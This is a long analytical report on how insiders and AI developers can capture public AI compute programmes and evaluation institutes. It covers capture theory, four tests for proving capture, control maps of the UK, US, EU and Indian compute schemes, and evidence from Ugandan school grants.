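# Capture of Public AI Computing and Evaluation Bodies by Insiders: How It Happens and How to Detect It

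## What counts as capture, and what has to be shown

Governments have begun to pay for their own AI infrastructure. Public compute programmes give researchers, small firms or government agencies time on AI chips. Governments also fund datasets and evaluation bodies. Evaluation bodies test AI models for capabilities and risks, and include the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a testing unit inside the US Commerce Department (the US centre). The officials who run such programmes have to deal with developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI models, and some of these officials used to work for one.

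Capture is the steady diversion of a public body or resource from its public purpose to the interests of a company or of the people who run the body, through the actions of that company or those people. The term comes from the study of regulators, where scholars have argued for decades about what it means and how to prove it. Much of that argument applies to AI bodies, but it needs some adjusting because a computing cluster doesn't regulate an industry and a testing institute may have no power to forbid anything.

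### An invented case

In a made-up example, a government buys a cluster of 2,000 AI chips. The charter reserves the cluster for university researchers and small firms that cannot pay commercial prices, and a panel of five decides who gets time on it. The panel's chair spent four years at a developer called Northway.

So far there is only a link. Anyone can find one with a search engine, which is probably why so many accusations offer nothing more.

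If the chair also still owns Northway shares when a laboratory with a Northway contract applies for 200,000 chip-hours, she has a conflict of interest, meaning a private interest that could sway her decision. The conflict exists even if she votes exactly as she would have without the shares. The usual remedy is recusal, which means she withdraws from that decision.

Influence is different. Suppose the chair knows from running similar jobs at Northway that another applicant has underestimated its needs by a factor of ten. She tells the panel, and it changes its ranking. Her background has changed a public decision, quite possibly for the better.

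Then suppose that over six rounds the share of chip-hours going to Northway's partners climbs from 10 to 45 per cent, although outside reviewers score their projects no higher than the rest. The minutes show that the chair introduced a new criterion, compatibility with "industry-standard tools", over her staff's objections, and that hardly anyone except Northway's partners could meet it. Together these facts establish capture, and the chair's employment history adds very little to the case.

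### From Stigler to a standard of proof

George Stigler gave capture theory its classic form in 1971, arguing that an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He proposed inferring a policy's purpose from who gains and who loses. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) consider this test far too easy to meet. They cite Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The problem is worse with a computing cluster, since any allocation gives chips to somebody.

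Carpenter and Moss speak of capture when regulation turns repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it therefore owes the reader:

- a model of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
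- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

One of their examples shows how evidence can fall short of proving capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railroads could be of great use to them, and that it would lean further toward their view as it aged. The letter records one interested man's prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that railroads captured the earliest national regulators. An email in which a developer's lobbyist called a testing institute "useful to us" would be the same kind of evidence.

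The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that even their best American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, falls short of full proof. They accept that they will miss some real capture because they think false alarms are currently more common. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor at Wake Forest University, sets the bar lower. At a panel reported by The Regulatory Review, he argued that when an agency frequently adopts rules favouring the firms it regulates, this "raises at least an inference of capture". An auditor can use Shapiro's standard to decide whether to open an inquiry and ask for the minutes, and the stricter one to decide whether to publish a verdict.

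### Capture without a payment

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, added the idea of cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook without anyone paying them to. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines American bank regulation before the crisis of 2007–2008. It begins with a Californian who sued Citibank over late fees in 1992. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank based its card business, applied to the fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator.

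It looks like capture, but Kwak stops short of calling it that. A bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad when officials made it, and one could argue in good faith that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. He asks why officials repeatedly sided with the industry on open questions. According to the online magazine ProMarket, he identified three ways this happens: regulators lean toward people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. The same could happen in AI. A tester who trained alongside a developer's scientists, admires their work and sees them at every conference may come to find a warning alarmist, even though nobody has offered her anything.

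Cultural capture is hard to prove. In a short post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing it from ideology, where officials act on their own view of the world. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he fully conceded the "identification problem", writing that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them and that data on social ties are scarce.

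### What interviews and news reports add

For AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that industry influence produced through an identifiable channel. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good policy, or when officials adopt a bad one without industry influence.

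Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, most of them in the United States: current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank and advocacy people. They approached nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Their interviewees picked out these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 |
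|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Yet most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture. The majority worried about weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic theory established firms want strict rules that keep rivals out. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. The sample is small and not random, and the interviews offer informed opinions about influence. They also took place before any government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. None of the experts suggested that companies were then seeking capture through governance structures,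 but this is weak evidence about allocation panels and testing institutes that have since had years to develop routines.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much broader view of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and the revolving door (movement of staff between a public body and the companies it deals with) to retaliation against whistleblowers and hyping technology. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from a search around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the closing negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the summits in South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025.

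Two team members labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had no match for 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. They ended up with 249 instances, and 11 articles had none.

The 249 instances include cases such as an executive complaining in public about unfair rules, so they should not be read as 249 captures. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how far capture extends or what causes it. The numbers also depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' pool and 3 per cent of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

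News coverage is good evidence that a particular event happened. The articles described ten high-profile revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In four of them, an official had a stake in a company while in office. Coverage cannot show how often officials move between government and industry, because it leaves out those who don't. It also rarely covers routine decisions, since reporters do not sit on allocation panels or read drafts of test reports. An auditor can take names and dates from the press but should expect to get the rest from records.

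### Four tests

When Wei and colleagues asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Against a target as loose as that, almost any decision can pass for service to the public. A cluster or a testing institute is an easier case, because somebody wrote down what it is for. This allows a narrower version of the Carpenter–Moss standard:

1. *Purpose.* The body has a stated public purpose, in a statute, a charter or a call for applications, that is definite enough for a decision to breach it.
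2. *Departure.* Its decisions depart from that purpose repeatedly, and an outsider with the records could measure by how much.
3. *Beneficiary.* An identifiable company gains from the departure, or the officials themselves do.
4. *Action.* Something that insiders did explains the departure better than a mistake, a shortage of money, an open change of policy or chance.

In the invented case, the charter sets the purpose, and the rise from 10 to 45 per cent without better reviews shows a departure from it. Northway's partners benefit, and so does Northway if their work makes its products worth more. The new criterion is the action. Without the minutes, the action test would fail, and the accurate finding would be an unexplained tilt toward one company's partners, which would be worth publishing if described that way.

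Carpenter and Moss would find the action test too weak in one respect, because it does not require intent. A chair who rewrites the criteria out of sincere admiration for her old colleagues' software has still diverted the cluster, even if she means the public no harm. Because intent is not required, the test includes cultural capture that leads to a decision, but it still excludes cultural capture that only affects attitudes within the body. A finding of capture therefore does not establish guilt, and whoever publishes one should say so.

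Insiders who can bend allocations can sometimes also get the charter rewritten so that every allocation complies with it, which defeats the purpose test. Comparing the current wording with earlier versions, and finding out who drafted the change, helps to catch this. A vote in parliament is an open change of policy, but a director's quiet edit may itself be what the auditor is looking for. Kwak's caution about hindsight also applies. Choosing the project that looked best at the time is not a departure from the charter's purpose, even if the project later fails.

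### Resources, judgements and administrators

Capture of a resource affects who gets something scarce, such as chip-hours. Chip-hours can be counted, and applicants who go without because others received them have a reason to complain. Capture of a judgement affects what an evaluation body concludes, and it is harder to see. In another invented example, testers extract dangerous instructions from a model in 30 of 100 attempts, and the published report calls the risk "limited". No record shows a loss, and a conscientious scientist might defend the word. An auditor would want to see earlier drafts, or the same body's report on a rival's model that also failed 30 times in 100. In some cases the captured judgement will be a decision not to run a test. Capture of a judgement may also do wider damage, since everyone who relies on the report is misled.

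An administrator, the official who runs a body or programme, can capture it without a developer's involvement. This fits a definition by Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence, cited by Kwak, in which regulators act from self-interest and so choose policies that an informed public would not support. A cluster director might steer computing time to his own research group. The head of an evaluation body might pick tests that no model will fail, because bad news would annoy the minister who sets the budget. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator, but their definition focuses on pressure from a regulated party and would tend not to cover an official who serves himself. An administrator who pushes a programme toward what he sincerely thinks best, with no gain to himself or to any company, may be exceeding his authority but does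 not meet the beneficiary test.

### Why these bodies hire from developers at all

Much of the relevant skill is inside the companies, so a government would find it difficult to avoid the problem by hiring nobody who has worked for a developer. Birhane and colleagues describe data, computing power, expertise and funding as so concentrated in industry that critical research has become hard to do without its involvement. Wei and colleagues note that university researchers often lack the machines to work on large models and depend on collaboration with companies that have them. One of their interviewees saw few credible leaders in AI policy who were unaffiliated with industry and would not seek a job there after government. Another recalled asking a small circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind,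 and a large percentage had.

Refusing such people also carries a risk. If a testing institute's staff cannot check a developer's claims, they have to take them on trust, which lets the developer shape the result without an insider. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, because it brings technical knowledge into government. But a congressional interviewee described a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer. An AI body can therefore expect to have developer-linked insiders. These are people in authority who have worked for a developer, hold a stake in one, are on its payroll or are looking for a job there. Such a link is a reason to check the person's decisions, but by itself it is weak evidence of capture.

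### The charge of capture as a weapon

Opponents of regulation have long used the charge of capture to defeat it. Carpenter and Moss complain that casual claims of capture tend to come with a demand to abolish the agency, a demand Stigler himself made. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, and cite L. Adler's study of how talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire trade. The same charge now appears in debates about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers may expose the public to capture in their haste to protect it from technology, and that fast innovation, unequal access to information and concentrated resources make the AI sector especially prone to capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capture among the reasons against a central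 AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. An auditor who documents failings at a public testing institute may well be helping people who want it closed.

The best reply is that capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when special interests reduce the public benefit of regulation but don't eliminate it. In an invented example, the cluster costs 50 million a year and yields research worth 90 million when the panel follows its charter. If favouritism destroys 20 million of that value, the public still gains 20 million a year, and the sensible response is to fix the panel. If it destroys 60 million, the public loses 20 million a year, and closure becomes a serious option. Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect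 that strong capture is far less common than weak, and ProMarket carries a similar judgement that capture alone rarely justifies full deregulation.

Closing a public body also benefits some companies. Without a public cluster, researchers go back to renting from companies or collaborating with them, and without a public testing institute, developers' own tests count for more. A critic who would profit from abolition can still be right. The four tests give the same result whoever brings the complaint, and if they show strong capture that reform cannot fix, even Carpenter and Moss would accept that the body should be abolished.

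## Finding who controls compute, data and evaluations

A control map is a table of the important decisions in a public programme and the people who make them. It helps auditors avoid investigating the wrong people. In the invented example, the panel's chair could tilt awards toward Northway's partners because she had the power to add a criterion. If a ministry director could instead hand out a fifth of the chip-hours without consulting the panel, an auditor who spent a month on the panel's minutes would have missed the person responsible.

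### Drawing the map

The auditor first lists the assets, such as the chips, the datasets and the reports of a testing institute, and then the control points for each. A control point is a decision that settles who gets a resource, what is tested or what is published. A computing programme usually has these:

- eligibility rules, which settle who may apply;
- scoring, which ranks the applicants;
- override, the power to depart from the ranking;
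- queue priority, which settles whose jobs run first among the winners;
- pricing, including who pays nothing;
- renewal, which can turn a six-month award into a lasting one;
- publication of the awards and the reasons for them.

The auditor records who decides at each control point, who appoints that person and who can reverse the decision. Most of this information is in charters, calls for applications, hosting contracts and the terms of use on a programme's website.

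The formal decision-maker may not be the real one. In a hypothetical programme, a board has approved its staff's ranking at all 40 of its meetings. The staff control the ranking, but the board could still veto it, so both belong on the map of who has control. Queue priority is also easy to miss. A university could win 200,000 chip-hours but use only 60,000 before the award expires because its jobs always wait behind other people's, and the scoring records would still look fair.

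The people who control a public dataset decide who may see the raw records, on what terms, and which records the government cleans and releases first. Control of an evaluation body lies with the people who choose the models and tests, settle the wording of the findings, and decide whether to publish them. AI developers may also hold some of this control from outside the state, because they can withhold access to their models before release.

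### The US resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, data, models and training from federal agencies, universities and companies, so the chips it relies on have no single owner. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads the programme, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. Participating companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners and over 800 supported projects.

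The map of a pool like this needs a separate line for each provider, because each company decides how much computing time to contribute and presumably when to stop.

NSF announced a permanent operator for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new NAIRR Operations Center, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run the national portal, coordinate the providers and train users. NSF controls the appointment because it invited bids through *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call from its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure.

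The operator has more influence than its title suggests because NSF made it responsible for establishing NAIRR's operating framework and success metrics, within goals that NSF and other federal partners set. An operator judged on the number of projects it serves has a reason to give each one little computing time, while one judged on breakthroughs has a reason to favour a few large laboratories. Both universities also run their own computing facilities, so the map should record whether the centre can steer users toward them. Doing so would serve the administrator's interests even if no developer were involved.

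### The UK's AI Research Resource

The hardware in the British programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), is easier to identify. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, contains 5,448 Nvidia superchips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied them and the University of Bristol operates them, according to the government's guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The University of Cambridge built its first AIRR machine, Dawn, with Intel and Dell. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced £36 million for more capacity at Cambridge, using AMD chips in Dell systems (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026).

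The government's current *AI Research Resource* page describes AIRR as a partnership between the government, the two universities, the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. A website that tracks changes to government pages keeps a July copy of *AI Research Resource* (2026) that doesn't list AMD. Comparing dated copies is an easy way to find out when a supplier joined, but an auditor needs the contracts to find out what a "partner" may decide.

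Projects can get computing time through several routes, which differ greatly in who chooses the recipients. Small projects can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour on one AI chip) through the Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A larger competition, the *AI open access call* (2026), closed in July 2026 and offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million, so six requests for the maximum would have exceeded the total.

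In that call, UKRI checked that each application was eligible, then sent every applicant up to five rival proposals to score. It kept reviewers and the proposals they scored in different pools, so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking others down. The proposals were then sorted into three tiers by score, and the top tier had priority. Lots could be used to choose between proposals in the middle tier, and also in the top tier if time ran short. A joint team from UKRI and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade made the final decision.

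An insider would find it fairly hard to bias this process at the scoring stage, because that stage uses a lottery. The process is more vulnerable before and after scoring. UKRI reserved the right to change the assessment process "as needed". UKRI and the department may also pause a winner's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", which gives them control of the queue.

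Peer review also covers only part of Isambard-AI's capacity. The open call accounted for about 17 per cent of the machine's theoretical maximum of roughly 48 million GPU-hours a year, which would require every chip to run all the time. Another block of up to 6 million hours over three years goes to a single group of researchers under UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. Fellows start with equal shares, and hours that one does not need can pass to another.

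### What the Action Plan proposed

The reserved shares owe much to a report that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at ministers' request. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) recommended expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and appointing "AIRR programme directors" with "significant autonomy" to allocate computing time. Clifford modelled the role on the American DARPA and the British ARIA, research agencies that let individual managers back risky projects. The directors would quickly give large amounts of computing time to projects of national importance, because he thought spreading it thinly would have little impact. The recommendation does not mention who would appoint the directors, how an unsuccessful applicant could appeal or when a director would have to step aside.

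Clifford also wanted the government to attract researchers and start-ups by combining computing time with access to proprietary datasets. This would put both under the same control, so a director who picks a company for computing time could also be giving it data that its rivals cannot get. The plan's fiftieth and last recommendation called for a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in companies, help them obtain computing sites and provide access to valuable public data. In return, the state would gain an economic stake in advanced AI and some influence over it.

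According to the notice *Expanding the AI Research Resource*, the government committed to all 50 recommendations. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out the government's allocation policy in July, promising "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality". It guaranteed dedicated computing time to AISI and Sovereign AI, and let each allocate its own share. AISI needs the chips for its own tests, and would be less independent if it had to ask permission for each one. Sovereign AI is more important to a map of who controls compute because it passes its share on to others.

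Its first competition, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), accepted applications from 30 June to 7 July. Applicants had to come from a university or a public research organisation and answer 17 questions. They also had to show that they had used such chips for frontier AI research before and that a lack of computing power, not of expertise, was holding them back. A one-week window favours groups that already know the call is coming. The notice described the exercise as a pilot while the machine was still being tested, which could explain the short window, but a permanent scheme with the same timetable would deserve scrutiny.

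Sovereign AI has since turned to companies. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* compares the unit to a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it". The unit offered start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each, and six received computing time in the first group. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* limits the offer to "a small number of strategically significant AI companies" and lists four criteria: strategic relevance, a path to growth, technical quality and a material need for computing power. It does not name the people who apply them. The unit later doubled the amount available, according to its announcement *We're doubling compute access for the UK's most ambitious AI startups*.

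The same unit buys shares in start-ups, pays for new datasets and runs a procurement scheme worth up to £180 million that includes a challenge to make AIRR more efficient. In November 2026 it invested in the chip designer Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million to buy novel chips for a future national supercomputer, so the British state could end up buying chips from a company it partly owns. Nothing in these announcements suggests that Fractile has had special treatment. But the state's interest as an investor could conflict with its interest as a buyer, so someone who doesn't answer to the people who made the investment has to be able to refuse the purchase.

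This kind of discretion can be justified. DSIT complained in the roadmap that older allocation processes were slow and fragmented, and rewarded keeping the machines busy over getting results. Committees of peers can be cautious, and a start-up may not survive a six-month wait. A director who makes a bold choice and writes down the reason is also easier to audit than a committee that averages its scores. Discretion becomes a problem when the same person sets the criteria, applies them and keeps no written reasons.

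### Europe and India

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership of the EU, participating countries and private members, develops and operates Europe's AI factories. These are centres built around public supercomputers, and the most advanced centres can train mainly mid-sized models. Countries may lend EuroHPC time on their machines, and it must use that time primarily for start-ups and small firms. EuroHPC may also use the EU's computing time to give free access to projects developing open frontier models, but only after an open EU-wide competition.

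The planned gigafactories are larger and mostly private. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), in force since January 2026, lets the EU pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. A consortium of companies and other organisations pays the rest and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion, for example, and the EU paid the maximum of €510 million and the host country paid the same, the consortium would pay €1.98 billion. Computing time is divided in proportion to these contributions, so the public side would get 34 per cent. EuroHPC's Governing Board would set the conditions only for the EU's 17 per cent.

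A public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that contribute, must approve certain decisions in advance:

- sensitive access agreements with entities from outside the EU;
- major changes of ownership or financial structure that affect public interests;
- a significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

It has no general say over which private customers use the consortium's share. Every January, the operator must send the Governing Board an audit report with data on how the EU's time was used, but this clause does not require anyone to publish the report. AI factories may also expand into gigafactories, with a consortium paying for the addition, so a machine that began as mostly public can later become mostly private. *EU overhauls EuroHPC*, an article in the trade publication Capacity, predicted the first calls for gigafactory projects during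 2026.

India's government set up the IndiaAI compute scheme in 2024 and 2025. Private cloud companies keep the chips and bid for a place on an approved list, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for eligible users. Control depends mainly on who gets onto the list, how the government settles the price and who counts as eligible.

### How control passes without a broken rule

Donated computing time is the least visible route to control. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory receives 100,000 free chip-hours on one company's cloud. Over a year, it stores its data there and writes its software around the company's tools. When the free hours run out, a rival offers the same service for 20 per cent less, but moving would take an engineer three months. The laboratory stays and pays full price from its public grant. The company has gained a customer through a public programme without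 anyone choosing that outcome.

NAIRR is exposed to vendor lock-in because so many companies contribute to it, although a shared portal should make switching easier. In Britain, Clifford recommended using a range of hardware providers to avoid lock-in, and DSIT promised systems that let users move their work between publicly owned machines and commercial clouds. An auditor can check that promise by asking how many users have moved and what it cost them.

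Technology suppliers can also gain a formal role, because the EU regulation allows them to join the consortium that runs a gigafactory. Consortium members may also take part in the organisations that are EuroHPC's private members. When suppliers join a consortium, the hosting agreement must include "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards". The regulation leaves the content of these safeguards to each hosting agreement, so the agreement is the first document to request. If no suppliers belong to the consortium, it must choose them through a fair and transparent tender.

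Reserves for emergencies and "strategic" projects take computing time out of ordinary competition. The British roadmap allows AIRR to be redirected during public health threats and security crises, and EuroHPC's board may write special access rules for strategic and security projects. Emergency reserves are reasonable, since epidemiologists shouldn't have to wait for peer review during an epidemic. But a reserve with no stated size could grow every year without any improper decision, so the map should record how large the reserve is, what allows someone to draw on it and when the unused part returns to other users.

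Companies can also gain influence through staff, most obviously by secondment, in which a company lends an employee to a public body and usually keeps paying the salary. The NAIRR pilot had a looser arrangement. When Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips, joined as a contributor, NSF announced that the company's team would help the pilot's staff match researchers with the most suitable resources. The company knows its own machines, so its help is valuable, but it also has an interest in which resources count as suitable. Someone on the public payroll should therefore have the final say over each match. According to NSF, the Defense Department, which doesn't sell chips, also offered the pilot expertise in allocating computing time.

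Influence over the criteria may matter most, because they are set before anyone applies or bids. DSIT's roadmap announced a library of test workloads for judging future computer purchases, which UKRI would develop with input from researchers, hardware innovators and vendors. A vendor whose chips run one kind of workload unusually well will want it in the library. The library is to be open source, so rivals can see the workloads and object, which is a better protection than keeping vendors out and guessing what their chips can do. The government also asked companies about their capabilities and their interest in partnership before expanding AIRR. Such requests are ordinary practice, but a phrase from one supplier's reply that later appears as a requirement in the tender is a possible warning sign.

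### Subsidy or partnership

Critics say that public computing programmes subsidise large companies in the name of research. The complaint has some merit even when a programme treats its users fairly, since most of the money for a cluster goes to the chipmaker. Raconteur's *UK AI funding* points out that Britain's plan to spend £400 million on chips for its next supercomputer does not require any of them to come from British firms, and that foreign owners control several prominent British chip companies. Free computing time can also train a generation of researchers on one supplier's tools.

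Governments say they could not build this computing capacity alone. In Europe the plainest argument is cost, since public money that would pay for one whole gigafactory can instead go toward almost three. But the European public gets only about a third of the computing time on each, so the total it controls stays about the same. It also gains private capacity on European soil, which the European Commission regards as part of the public interest in co-investment. Another argument is speed. In July 2025 DSIT warned that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and it hoped that private partners could build new ones quickly. Companies also have the current hardware. The AMD chips at Cambridge were among the most advanced available, and a university could not have designed anything comparable.

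Buying chips from Nvidia or AMD is poor evidence of capture, because almost any programme would have to buy from one of a few companies. Governments have less reason to rely on a company to run a system, since they can pay one to build a cluster and still have public employees choose the users. Under DSIT's roadmap, private partners may "potentially operate" future AIRR machines. If a company operates one, the contract should state whether the company can see its competitors' applications, change the order of the queue or refuse a job.

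### A completed map

The map below covers AIRR in late 2026, including the data and evaluation work that shares its computing time. It draws on the *AI open access call*, the roadmap and the website of Sovereign AI. "Not named" means these documents contain no name, so the entry is a question for the auditor to put to the programme.

| Control point | Who decides | Who appoints them | Who can reverse the decision |
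|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of chip supplier | Government funds the purchase; the person who chooses is not named | Not named | Hard for anyone to reverse before the next purchase |
| Eligibility for the open call | UKRI and the business department | Their own management | Ministers, by changing policy |
| Scoring in the open call | Rival applicants, in separate pools | Nobody; they become reviewers by applying | The joint UKRI and department team |
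| Final awards in the open call | The joint team | UKRI and the department | Not named |
| Start-ups' share | Sovereign AI | Ministers, as the unit is part of government | Not named |
| AISI's share | AISI | Ministers, as AISI is part of government | Ministers |
| Queue priority | UKRI and the department, which may pause users | Their own management | Not named |
| Price | Government; users pay nothing, but subsidy rules limit awards to companies | Voters, indirectly | Ministers and Parliament |
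| Renewal after 6 or 12 months | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Publication of awards and reasons | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Funding of new datasets | Sovereign AI | Ministers | Not named |
| Which models AISI tests | AISI, and the developer where a test needs pre-release access | Ministers for AISI; the company for itself | Ministers for AISI; the company for its own access |

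## Judging whether oversight is weak enough to invite capture

The map of Britain's AI Research Resource has several gaps, where no public document names anyone who can reverse a decision. These gaps don't satisfy any of the four tests for capture, because a decision that nobody can check may still be honest. But an auditor can use the gaps to find where capture would be easy to carry out and hard to notice.

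Much of the best evidence on these conditions comes from school grants in Uganda, village roads in Indonesia and municipal governments in Brazil, where economists found ways to measure missing money and fraud. We can only infer that their results apply to a computing cluster or a testing institute, and that inference is safer for some conditions than for others.

### A theory of who gets captured

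Since the *Federalist Papers* of the 1780s, many people have assumed that local elites capture small governments more easily than large ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000) models when this is true.

In the model, two parties compete for the votes of poor, middle-income and rich people. Informed voters lean toward the party whose policy would leave them better off, and uninformed voters lean toward the party that spends more on its campaign. Some of the rich pay into a lobby, which offers both parties money in return for policies the rich like. A party in a local election ends up choosing the policy that gives the highest value of V:

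V = bₚaₚUₚ + bₘaₘUₘ + bᵣ(aᵣ + L × x × G)Uᵣ

The letters p, m and r stand for the poor, middle-income and rich. For each class, b is its share of the population, a is the fraction of its members who are informed, and U is their welfare under the policy. L is the fraction of the rich who pay into the lobby. The power of campaign money to win votes is x, which grows with the share of uninformed voters, and G is the party's chance of winning. If everyone is informed, each a equals 1 and x equals 0, so the party maximises average welfare.

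In a hypothetical district, 50 per cent of people are poor, 40 per cent have middle incomes and 10 per cent are rich. The informed share is 20 per cent among the poor, 50 per cent in the middle group and 90 per cent among the rich. Half the rich pay into the lobby, the party has an even chance of winning, and x is 0.61, the same as the uninformed share of voters. The poor then have a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. The rich have a weight of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.61 × 0.5), or about 0.105, which is slightly more than the poor have, although there are five times as many poor people. The lobby adds only about 0.015 to the weight of the rich, which would otherwise be 0.09 because so many of them are informed.

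Capture therefore gets worse when few voters are informed, when the rich know much more than the poor, and when the rich organise well. It also gets worse when one party is almost sure to win, because the lobby's money is then more likely to buy a policy. Lobbies usually have less reason to spend when voters are unpredictable.

These factors can have opposite effects on capture. Voters may know less about local than national politics, but local elections may also be harder to predict. Bardhan and Mookherjee expect decentralisation to increase capture in very unequal districts and reduce it in more equal ones. In a longer version of the work, Bardhan and Mookherjee (1999) add that power-sharing between parties limits capture of national government. They conclude that only fieldwork can show which level is more prone to capture in a given place.

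The parts of the model about knowledge and organisation apply better to AI bodies than the parts about elections, since nobody votes for an allocation panel. Developers are few and can pay people to follow a public programme full time, while the students and small firms who might use a cluster are scattered and may not know it exists. The model also gives little reason to expect that moving decisions from a ministry to regional universities would prevent capture. A university with one large industrial partner could be easier to capture than the ministry.

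### School grants in Uganda

In the early 1990s Uganda's central government paid a fixed sum per pupil for textbooks, chalk and other school supplies, and sent the money through district offices. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, compared what the government had sent between 1991 and 1995 with what 250 primary schools had received. On average, the schools received 13 per cent of the money. In the yearly figures, 73 per cent of schools received less than 5 per cent of their entitlement. The average had risen to only 22 per cent by 1995.

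The researchers could also tell that the money had disappeared between the districts and the schools. Cheque records showed that the central government had released nearly all of it, and district records showed that it had arrived there. No district reported unspent grants or returned any. The schools' books were fairly reliable, because parents paid most of the costs and wanted accounts, and because schools gained no funding by understating their receipts. According to stories the survey team collected, officials spent grants on allowances for councillors and local officers. When a payment arrived, well-connected citizens would meet district officials to decide how to use it.

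Most schools did not know they were entitled to the grant, so officials could keep it without causing a political fuss. Teachers knew their salaries and would have protested if they had not been paid. Schools in better-off communities also secured a larger share of their grants. An earlier World Bank analysis found that the richest and poorest households benefited about equally from spending on primary schools, but it used budget figures and was badly wrong about the money that reached schools. An auditor who relies on a programme's announced chip-hours, without asking users what they received, could make the same mistake.

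The Ugandan government responded by publishing its monthly transfers to districts in newspapers, including local-language editions. A second survey found that the average school received 82 per cent of its grant in 2001, up from 24 per cent in 1995 (Reinikka and Svensson, *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, 2005). The median school's share rose from zero to 82 per cent. To isolate the effect of the newspapers, Reinikka and Svensson used each school's distance from the nearest newspaper outlet. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant formula and the payment dates, and their schools gained more after the campaign began.

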